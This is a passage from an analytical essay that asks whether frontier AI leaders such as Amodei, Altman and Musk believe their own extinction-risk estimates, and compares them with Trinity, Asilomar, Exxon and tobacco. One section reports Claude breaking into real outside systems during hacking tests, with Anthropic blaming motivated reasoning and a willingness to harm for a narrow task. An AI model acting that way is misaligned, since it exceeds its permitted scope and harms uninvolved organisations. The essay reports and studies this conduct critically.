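The method hardly works for an AI executive. It relies on the pessimist wanting money to enjoy before the end, but a man with $10 billion can already buy anything he is likely to want in the next ten years, and another $100 million would add nothing. If he refused the bet, an observer couldn't tell whether he thought the risk was low or was just too rich to need the money.

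### Saving, borrowing and children

If Sumner is right that a doom bet is just a loan, people who expect doom should borrow more and save less than their neighbors. For someone on an ordinary salary, the effect would be small. A 25 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is like an extra discount of about 2.8 percent a year on money he hopes to spend ten years from now. People's impatience varies by more than that, so an observer couldn't identify him from his bank statements.

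A billionaire's finances are less informative again. He isn't saving for retirement in any meaningful sense, and founders often borrow against their shares to avoid selling them and paying tax. There is also a problem with the direction of the evidence. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has as little reason to save as someone who expects it to kill everybody, and Amodei, for one, thinks both outcomes are quite possible. (The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders to give away most of their shares run into much the same difficulty.)

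Family plans seem more promising as evidence than savings, because most people care more about their children than their money, but someone who believed the risk was large might still have a child. Altman recently became a father and calls raising a child "significantly underhyped", according to Munis in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to*. If he put the risk at 25 percent, he would still think the child had a 75 percent chance of escaping disaster, perhaps in a much richer and healthier world. He might also think that a short happy life was better than none. A parent who put the risk at 90 percent might reason differently, but no lab leader has given a figure near that.

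### Worried before they had companies

Careers are better evidence, because they take years and leave dated records. Amodei's record starts with a 62-page transcript, dated 27 October 2013, of a strategy debate between him, Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. Alexander points out that Amodei didn't work in tech at the time and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he had no product to advertise or share price to support.

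By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He was afraid that AI would become an arms race in which companies let safety slide. "Can we make them cooperate as well?" he asked about the labs. "My hope is that we can." Alexander describes him in those years as constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release, which probably made him unpopular with colleagues who wanted to release it.

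Amodei was already worried about a race in the 2017 interview, four years before he founded Anthropic. This counts against the suspicion that he talks about rivals because they give him an excuse to build, since he didn't invent the worry to justify the company. But founding Anthropic added a competitor to the race he had hoped to prevent.

Musk's early concern about AI seems to have lost him a friend, Google co-founder Larry Page. He says that he used to stay at Page's house and argue with him about AI safety, and that Page once called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. By his account, the friendship ended over OpenAI, and especially over his recruiting Sutskever. Musk gave this account, reported in Fortune (2023), years after the quarrel, when he had already started xAI and had a reason to present himself as having always cared about safety. His public warning from 2014 is more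 reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on his memory.

Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, that the world needed "a Manhattan project for ai", as the reporter Andrew Marantz recounts on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Fortune (2023) lists fear of AI's power among his reasons for founding the company. Private statements are usually more believable, but Altman was writing to a very rich man whose fears about AI were already public, and he would have known which arguments might appeal to him. The Manhattan Project also built the bomb, so the comparison suggests that from the beginning Altman wanted to make AI first as well as prevent its dangers.

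These records are good evidence that Amodei, Musk and Altman were sincere then, but weaker evidence of what they believe now, because they have since had a decade or more of new information and a great deal of money at stake. Suppose that 70 percent of people who believed in the danger in 2015 still do, and that 20 percent of those who didn't believe in it then do now. An observer who knew nothing of a leader's past, and gave even odds that he believed in 2015, should be 45 percent confident that he believes today. If the early record makes the observer 90 percent sure about 2015, that confidence rises to 65 percent, and more old transcripts could raise it to 70 percent at most.

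### What people gave up by leaving

Employees who quit provide a standard for judging executives' conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, believing the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He risked $2 million of equity by refusing to promise not to criticize OpenAI. That could easily be most of what an employee owns, whereas a billionaire's shelter costs him a thousandth of his fortune. Kokotajlo says he thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and his conduct is consistent with that estimate.

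Alexander estimates that Jacob Coxon, who accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. The Korea Daily reports that he had considered moving into safety research instead. He told the Wall Street Journal that he and his colleagues were shocked by METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Because his decision has a specific cause and date, it is easier to believe than a general change of heart.

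Other departures are harder to interpret. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of future AI systems remained at the company, but he couldn't vouch for everyone's reasons for leaving. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google DeepMind in September 2026, wrote that his team's goal was to make AI cheaper and faster and that he didn't think this was good for people at the moment. He also wrote that nobody can be certain superintelligence would destroy humanity, and a person can resign over such a risk without thinking it likely.

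If 10 percent of employees who feared catastrophe would quit and give up a fortune because of that fear, and 1 percent of the others would do so for some other reason, an observer who started at even odds should be 91 percent confident that an employee who did so feared catastrophe. An employee's decision to stay would lower the observer's confidence only from 50 to 48 percent, because 90 percent of those who feared catastrophe would stay too.

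No chief executive of a frontier lab has made a comparable sacrifice, but it isn't obvious what one would look like. Amodei already owns his Anthropic shares, so he could resign and remain a multibillionaire. He would lose control of the company, and if he believes that Anthropic makes the world safer, he would also think that leaving made a catastrophe more likely. He did leave OpenAI after years of arguments about safety, but he left to start a rival, which made him rich.

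Motivated reasoning can also spread through a whole company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that staff take their idea of a reasonable view from the majority around them and from their own incentives. He isn't surprised when a company decides that humanity would be better off if that company won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

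## One company's record argued both ways

Critics often accuse Anthropic of the kind of reasoning Kokotajlo described. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a detailed case that Anthropic's conduct fits a company set on winning. The argument was prompted by Anthropic's defense of its leaked draft bill, which Calvin wrote on 19 October was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei replied on X two days later with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

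### The two lists

Mowshowitz sets out both men's items, which the table shortens. The rows are not pairs.

| Calvin: signs of a company set on winning | Amodei: costly acts done for safety |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Work on SB 53 and other state laws |
| Deals for $500 billion of compute | Strict safeguards against biological misuse |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Holding Mythos back from general release |
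| Heavy use of its own compute to speed up AI research | The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| The revised scaling policy | The dispute with the Pentagon |
| A second, weaker safety framework | Support for export controls |
| A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude | Refusing customers based in China or under Chinese control |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Detailed public reports on its models |
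| The leaked draft bill | Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Amodei called Calvin's first four items ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

His answer on the first four is weaker than it looks. Those four may predate his call for pacing, but he gave his 25 percent figure in September 2025, and Anthropic didn't confirm its chip team until August 2026. If he believed the figure when he gave it, he believed it while the company was hiring chip designers.

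The second safety framework also deserved more attention. Calvin says it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally, yet Anthropic considers internal use a greater misalignment risk than customers' use.

The compute deals matter because they make stopping expensive. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's buildout. Calvin's total is ten times the announced plan. A lab needs revenue from new models to pay bills this large, so a leader who thought he might soon have to stop would be wary of signing. But he could still use the chips for safety research or rent them out during a pause, and a leader who believes he must stay at the frontier has to buy chips.

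Claude's 26 percent share of development tasks is harder to interpret. A leader who feared AI speeding up its own development, as Amodei says he does, would want to measure the figure and might try to hold it down. A leader who only wanted to impress investors might be happy to see it rise.

The remark about second place followed the White House accord of 29 September, in which six US companies made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The remark committed the speaker to nothing, and it overstates Amodei's view, which is only that the race to the top works much better from the front.

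### Sacrifices that also help the business

Several of the acts on Amodei's list both hurt and helped Anthropic. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers, for example, costs it sales but also makes it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude through distillation. The refusal fits Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will get powerful AI first, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks human extinction is.

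Export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, raise the same difficulty. They slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, has accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed, although they too depend on selling access to closed models.

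OpenAI would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but Mowshowitz says it has stopped supporting export controls. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't seem to determine a lab's position, and Anthropic's continued support is slightly better evidence of conviction than it would be if every American lab supported the controls.

At the closing price on 20 November, the stock gift of 5 percent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion. But if the company issued new shares for the fund, all its owners shared the cost, and the seven co-founders own only about a tenth of the company. Each co-founder would then have given up a little over $1 billion. Since each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity anyway, the gift would take only about $200 million from what each planned to keep. It also came shortly before the share sale, when a company worth over a trillion dollars had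 reason to show that the public would benefit. Like the co-founders' pledge, the gift is weak evidence of how large a risk Amodei believes in.

### Four acts put to the test

Two acts from each list show how much the evidence can change an observer's view of whether a leader is sincere. A sincere leader believes roughly the risk he states, while an insincere one privately thinks the risk is tiny and wants to win.

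Roko's Basilisk (2026), a newsletter, reports that Anthropic confirmed its chip team to Reuters on 5 August and that Reuters linked the decision to a chip shortage. Memorandum, another newsletter, calls Anthropic the last of the large model builders to make this move, after Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A sincere leader who thinks safety depends on being at the frontier would want a secure supply of chips, and so would an insincere leader. The sincere leader might hesitate a little more, because cheaper computing speeds up the whole program.

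The letter to Congress is more damaging. In tests of its hacking ability, Claude broke into the real computer systems of outside organizations. The testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later revised that explanation, blaming a security failure but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

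A sincere leader who wanted strict laws would want Congress to hear about those alignment problems, since they are some of the best evidence for his case, while an insincere leader would prefer to blame the setup. But a sincere leader's company might also have sent the letter, either because staff wrote it carelessly or because it reflected an honest early judgment. The letter also fits badly with the theory that Anthropic advertises danger to sell its product, since it played down the danger to lawmakers.

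Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals use this as a selling point (Constantin). *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. A sincere leader would accept complaints from honest biologists in order to stop a few dangerous customers, while an insincere one would filter about as strictly as his rivals did, which would protect him from most of the blame if something went wrong. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters, which is some evidence against his sincerity, although a careful company could also have missed it.

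The Pentagon dispute began because Anthropic would not support using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to comply or lose $200 million, Fortune reported. Anthropic refused, and the administration designated it a supply-chain risk, as Amodei discussed in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The $200 million was a little over 2 percent of a year's revenue at the late-2025 rate, but the designation could also scare off government contractors.

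An insincere leader would probably have accepted vague wording and kept the contract, unless he expected staff and customers to reward him for refusing. A sincere leader might have refused, or given in to keep his influence over how the military uses AI. Platformer argues that if Anthropic had given in, nothing would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to build the systems the company was founded to prevent. Still, someone can object to mass surveillance without thinking that AI might end humanity, so the dispute is better evidence of Amodei's principles than of his estimate of the risk.

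The percentages below are invented, and the last column assumes an observer who starts at even odds.

| Act | Sincere leaders who would do it | Insincere leaders who would do it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip team | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Letter to Congress | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Biological safeguards | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| Pentagon refusal | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 60% |

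### How the choice of evidence decides the answer

If the four acts were independent, an observer who considered only Calvin's two would end up 31 percent confident that Amodei is sincere, while one who considered only Amodei's two would end up 75 percent confident. An observer who considered all four would end up 57 percent confident, close to where they started.

Both men had many decisions to choose from. Suppose Anthropic makes 200 notable decisions a year, and that 10 percent of them look bad if its leader is sincere and 30 percent if he is not. Calvin needed nine bad-looking decisions, and he would have 20 to choose from in the first case and 60 in the second. His ability to fill a list is therefore almost no evidence either way. The seriousness of the worst items matters more, and so does anything damaging that a determined critic looked for and couldn't find. Amodei kept to the same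 period as Calvin, the past year, which at least prevented him from using examples from as far back as 2022.

The hacking incidents could have supplied evidence for both lists. Calvin chose the letter, while Amodei could have pointed to the search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After finding that its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a case, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million and published the results, including a fourth break-in. A fairer method would fix the questions in advance, for example by checking whether Anthropic kept every promise in its 2023 scaling policy, then doing the same for OpenAI and Google.

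Outsiders also have trouble checking how much Anthropic gave up through these acts. Amodei says the company had its Mythos-class models in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June, but only the labs know how large that lead was. Lost sales are just as hard to see. In an earlier statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic will not build some products "even if they would make money", and that its annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. If caution had reduced its sales by a tenth, the rate would otherwise have reached about $7.8 billion, and nobody outside could have noticed the difference. The Pentagon dispute is unusual because the other side announced the penalty.

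Embedded evaluators might be able to check some of these costs, but Karpf doubts they would stay independent. He expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they sit beside its staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much.

Mowshowitz thinks several of Amodei's acts were forced, and the chip shortage may have forced one of Calvin's. Either kind of leader would take a forced act, so it doesn't help distinguish them. If there was an even chance that legal advice would have required the strict biological filters anyway, their likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

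Amodei acknowledges that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. Experts made a broader charge to the Associated Press in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). That may be partly true, but a critic who treats every sacrifice as disguised selfishness gives every act a ratio of 1, so no conduct could change his mind.

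### Eighteen acts and one strategy

Amodei's main reply was that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized follows from Anthropic's basic strategy, which requires it to be at the frontier. This is a reasonable defense. If Calvin's first four items all follow from one decision to stay at the frontier, they should count as roughly one sign of ambition rather than four. If each sign has the chip team's ratio of 0.89, one would lower an observer's confidence from 50 to 47 percent, while four independent signs would lower it to 39 percent.

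The same correction applies to Amodei. His support for export controls and his company's ban on Chinese-controlled customers both follow from his wish to keep powerful AI from authoritarian states, so the second adds little evidence once an observer knows about the first.

In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer a single plan from Anthropic's conduct. On this reading, the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to use its lead for alignment research, and then finishes the job. Such a plan would explain both the chips and the safeguards. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

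Mowshowitz comes close to accepting both lists. He agrees that the acts Amodei cites required substantial sacrifices and doesn't think any of them were "nefarious schemes", but he is deeply disappointed by other things the company has done. He thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available labs and still not be good enough. This view is more plausible than either list alone, but he is judging the company's conduct, and a leader could build up the same mixed record whether he put the risk at 2 percent or 25 percent.

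Other critics think the contradiction is too large to excuse. In November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. So8res (2026) argues more usefully, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, that anyone who builds superintelligence because he can't stop the race has an even greater duty to do everything he can to change the circumstances that force him to race. By that standard, Amodei's work on state laws counts for more than his filters or his stock gift, and the leaked bill is the most damaging item on Calvin's list.

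If CA23 describes the plan correctly, the plan's middle step would best separate the two kinds of leader, because only someone who feared the next model would pause and use up a lead he had worked so hard to get. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then, so a sincere leader's pause might be too short for outsiders to tell from an ordinary delay.

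## Earlier technologists and firms that went ahead despite the danger

For some earlier projects that people thought dangerous, historians can find out roughly what the participants privately believed, because participants gave long interviews, governments declassified reports, and courts made companies hand over their memos. Nobody outside Anthropic can look up Amodei's private beliefs in this way. The earlier cases can test the method of inferring beliefs from conduct, by comparing what an observer would have inferred with what the participants turned out to believe.

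### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Each fusion would release heat that caused more fusions, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb anyway, in the Trinity test.

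Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did not remember the physicists as having gambled with everybody's life. He had checked Teller's idea that the bomb might ignite the air in 1942 and found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that by the time of the test he was completely certain the air would not burn. He worried only that a part he had helped design might fail and spoil the explosion.

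A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a report they finished in 1946, a year after the test. They deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than they probably do. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at over 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about one million degrees, and told the public that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins".

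Not everyone on the Manhattan Project was sure that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that the physicists could not strictly rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Edward Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, Trinity, that July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the Trinity flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

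In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure the missing fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke report that the experimenters weren't told directly why anyone wanted the data, and that fusion proved even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The accelerator also helped with hydrogen bomb research, so it is only partial evidence of fear. Still, a government that pays to check a calculation probably has some doubt about it, whatever its scientists have told newspapers.

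Inferring beliefs from conduct works fairly well here. An observer would have correctly inferred from Oppenheimer's trip that he was alarmed in 1942. The observer would also have inferred from the test that the physicists thought the risk very small, as most of them did. The second inference is unusually strong because the physicists would have burned along with everyone else if they had been wrong.

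### Compton's three in a million

Compton is the only person in the story who supposedly put a number on the risk he would accept. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that he had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth were more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

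If Compton meant this and judged gambles by their average result, he thought the end of the world was about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. A leader who judges the same way and builds AI at a 25 percent risk can think the end of the world is at most three times as bad as AI is good. Compton reportedly also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. This is striking given the race with Germany, since a German bomb would have carried the same risk.

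But the number may not be real. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Philip Ball wonders in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

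Compton's worry seems to have been real. Teller recalled, in an interview for Web of Stories, that Compton took the idea seriously enough to use it as a main argument for giving the bomb work a separate site. Bethe thought that Compton had never seen the calculations and that he kept worrying after the specialists had stopped. Leaders can evidently be more or less frightened than their own experts.

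The physicists sincerely believed the test was safe, but that doesn't show they had checked it well enough. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review and that the scientists had a motive to reach the convenient answer. In 1954 Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times that because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance of a comparable mistake in the ignition calculation, and that such a mistake would have left a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The risk would then have been 10 in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

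An observer could also wrongly infer fear from restraint, as Germany's bomb project shows. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the thought of the Earth becoming "a glowing star". Germany then never pursued the bomb with much conviction, but according to Nautilus this was because the scientists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war, rather than out of fear.

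### Staying after the rival dropped out

The Manhattan Project came close to testing whether people who build a weapon only because a rival is building one will stop when the rival does. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had started work on the bomb in 1939 because he thought Hitler might get one and that only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes asking to leave Los Alamos and sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

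Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, and he asked some of them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious. They wanted to see whether the test would confirm the calculations before they joined the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared damaging their careers. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says that the project's purpose gradually changed from deterring an enemy's bomb to using their own. Oppenheimer gave a simpler explanation in a postwar speech quoted in a Los Alamos National Laboratory publication: "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing".

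This is one man's memory, published four decades later, and the war with Japan gave people a serious reason to continue. But it is a reason to doubt AI leaders' offers to stop if everyone else does. The fear of Germany was sincere, and for many of these scientists it had been the main motive. When that fear disappeared, they found other motives, and hardly anyone's conduct changed. Hassabis may have been just as sincere at Davos when he said he would probably support a universal pause, but his sincerity may be an equally poor guide to what he would do.

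Rotblat's own conduct would also have misled an observer. He suspected from the start of 1944 that Germany could not finish first, but he kept working for most of the year in case it found a shortcut, so he looked just like colleagues who had no doubts. When he resigned, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying. Checking its dates discredited the accusation, but the chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Colleagues who believed it would have learned nothing about his view of the bomb from his resignation, even though he had resigned on principle.

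### When the biologists stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, soon became much easier to make. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment. They could not enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied.

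The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier, and to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into rules for the scientists it paid.

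Several things made stopping easier than it would be for a frontier lab. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people in them mostly knew one another, so cheating would have been hard to hide. Many of them depended on the NIH, which could cut off their money. There was almost nothing to sell yet, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, started only in 1976. A pause therefore cost mainly a few months of scientific priority, and because everyone paused, nobody lost much of that. (Money was already getting closer, though. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium.)

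Fear of lawsuits also helped. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident, and participants later recalled that this made them take the decision more seriously. Berg thought the approach would work only if scientists acted early, and wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Frontier AI is also controlled by a few organizations, but they are companies whose investors want growth.

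Some of these biologists feared an epidemic, but an observer would have been wrong to infer from the moratorium that they all did. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the conference he wanted the moratorium to end, and others there feared regulation more than bacteria. A pause is easy to join when it requires little sacrifice and everyone else is observing it. If 95 percent of the scientists who feared an accident would have joined, and 70 percent of those who did not, an observer who thought a scientist 50 percent likely to be afraid should raise that estimate to only 58 percent after learning that he joined. Berg's decision in 1971 is much better evidence of fear, because he gave up an experiment he wanted to do before anybody had asked his competitors to give up theirs.

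### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon began studying global warming in the 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They compared each projection with observed temperatures.

| Measure | Exxon's projections | Academic and government projections |
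|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score | 67–75%, depending on the measure and the models included | 69% |

A skill score of 100 percent means a projection matched later temperatures perfectly, and a score below zero means it did worse than assuming no warming. Between 63 and 83 percent of Exxon's projections were statistically consistent with later temperatures, depending on the method of comparison. The company's scientists expected the human effect on climate to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel reported that it had detected a human effect.

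In public, Exxon's leaders treated climate projections as unreliable. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that they rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Yet an internal Exxon projection from 1982 had implied a difference of 1.3°C. A 1988 internal memo had proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

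By 2000, Exxon's own scientists had been briefing management for two decades about the substantial warming they expected. The company kept investing in oil and gas and expressed doubt about warming, so an outside observer could reasonably have inferred that it didn't expect much.

A company's decision to go ahead with a dangerous project doesn't show that it doubts the danger, because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a project earns a company $10 billion and does $100 billion of damage around the world, 1 percent of it to the company itself. The company comes out $9 billion ahead even if it is certain about the damage. Engineering plans are better evidence of what a company believes, because the company pays for mistakes in them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2015 that the designers of a Canadian offshore gas project in the 1990s had allowed for half a meter of sea-level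 rise from global warming. The owners included Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, and Exxon's Canadian affiliate.

This evidence calls for some caution, because what a company's scientists expect isn't necessarily what its chief executive believes, and Raymond may honestly have distrusted them. Exxon also didn't hide everything, since 5 of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry and supported campaigns for divestment, and that their study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Those ties could affect how they describe the company's motives, but they matter less for the projections, which anyone can check against measured temperatures.

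### What the tobacco companies knew

The tobacco papers are more damning because they include the views of people close to the top. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds surveyed the research and reported that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco industry scientists toured American companies and laboratories, and wrote that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

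In January 1954 most of the tobacco companies publicly claimed, in a joint newspaper advertisement, that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. In 1994, 31 years after Yeaman's memo, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The public learned mainly through leaks and lawsuits what the companies had known, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived people for decades.

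Selling cigarettes didn't show that tobacco executives thought they were safe, because the customers bore the risk of cancer. Liggett's decision to withhold a potentially safer cigarette was more telling. The company developed it in the 1970s and found that it caused fewer tumors in mice, but never sold it. One of its scientists later testified that the company's lawyers feared that selling it would amount to admitting that every other brand was dangerous. Liggett would have had less to fear if it had really thought its ordinary cigarettes were harmless, but outsiders couldn't draw that inference until they knew the new one existed.

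Tobacco companies competed fiercely for smokers, yet they cooperated in denying the dangers of smoking. So competition did not stop them from acting together when it suited all of them.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Private belief | Public statement | Conduct | Competition | Who bore the harm, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–45 | Specialists thought it practically impossible; Compton may have worried for longer | None until after the war, then reassurance | Checked the physics and ran the test | Feared German bomb | Everyone, including the physicists |
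| Staying at Los Alamos, 1944–45 | Some thought the original reason had gone | None, because of secrecy | Nearly all stayed | No rival close to a bomb, but still at war with Japan | Japanese civilians, and later anyone in a nuclear war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Mixed, from real fear to impatience | Open warning | Stopped, then resumed with precautions | Scientific rivalry among a few laboratories | Laboratory workers first, then the public |
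| Exxon, from 1977 | Company scientists expected warming and forecast it well | Doubt | Kept investing in oil and gas | Other oil producers | Mostly other people, decades later |
| Tobacco, from 1953 | Senior people accepted the cancer link and addiction | Denial | Kept selling and advertising | Rivals in sales, allies in denial | Customers |
| Frontier AI | Unknown | Open warning, with figures of 10–25% from two leaders | Kept building, with some delays | Intense | Everyone, including the leaders |

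Inferring beliefs from conduct worked best for the Trinity test, where the people deciding would have died if they were wrong, and worst for Exxon and the tobacco companies, where the harm fell on others. When the risk is extinction, AI leaders are closer to the Trinity physicists, because they would die too. For lesser disasters, such as a cyberattack that ruins other companies or a bioweapon that kills people far away, they are closer to Exxon, because they could keep the profit while others suffered the harm.

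The Los Alamos physicists, however, could do a calculation that convinced nearly all of them that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. AI leaders have no comparable calculation, and two of them say the risk from AI is at least 10 percent. If those two mean it, they are going ahead with a project that they think has a substantial chance of killing them too, which no one in these earlier cases did.

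### Danger hidden and danger announced

Exxon and the tobacco companies played down a danger that their own people took seriously, while Amodei and Musk publicly warn of one. The older cases support two conflicting rules. One is that companies are always more worried in private than in public, which would put Amodei's true estimate above 25 percent. The other is that companies say whatever is profitable, which could put his estimate far below 25 percent if fear helps to sell AI.

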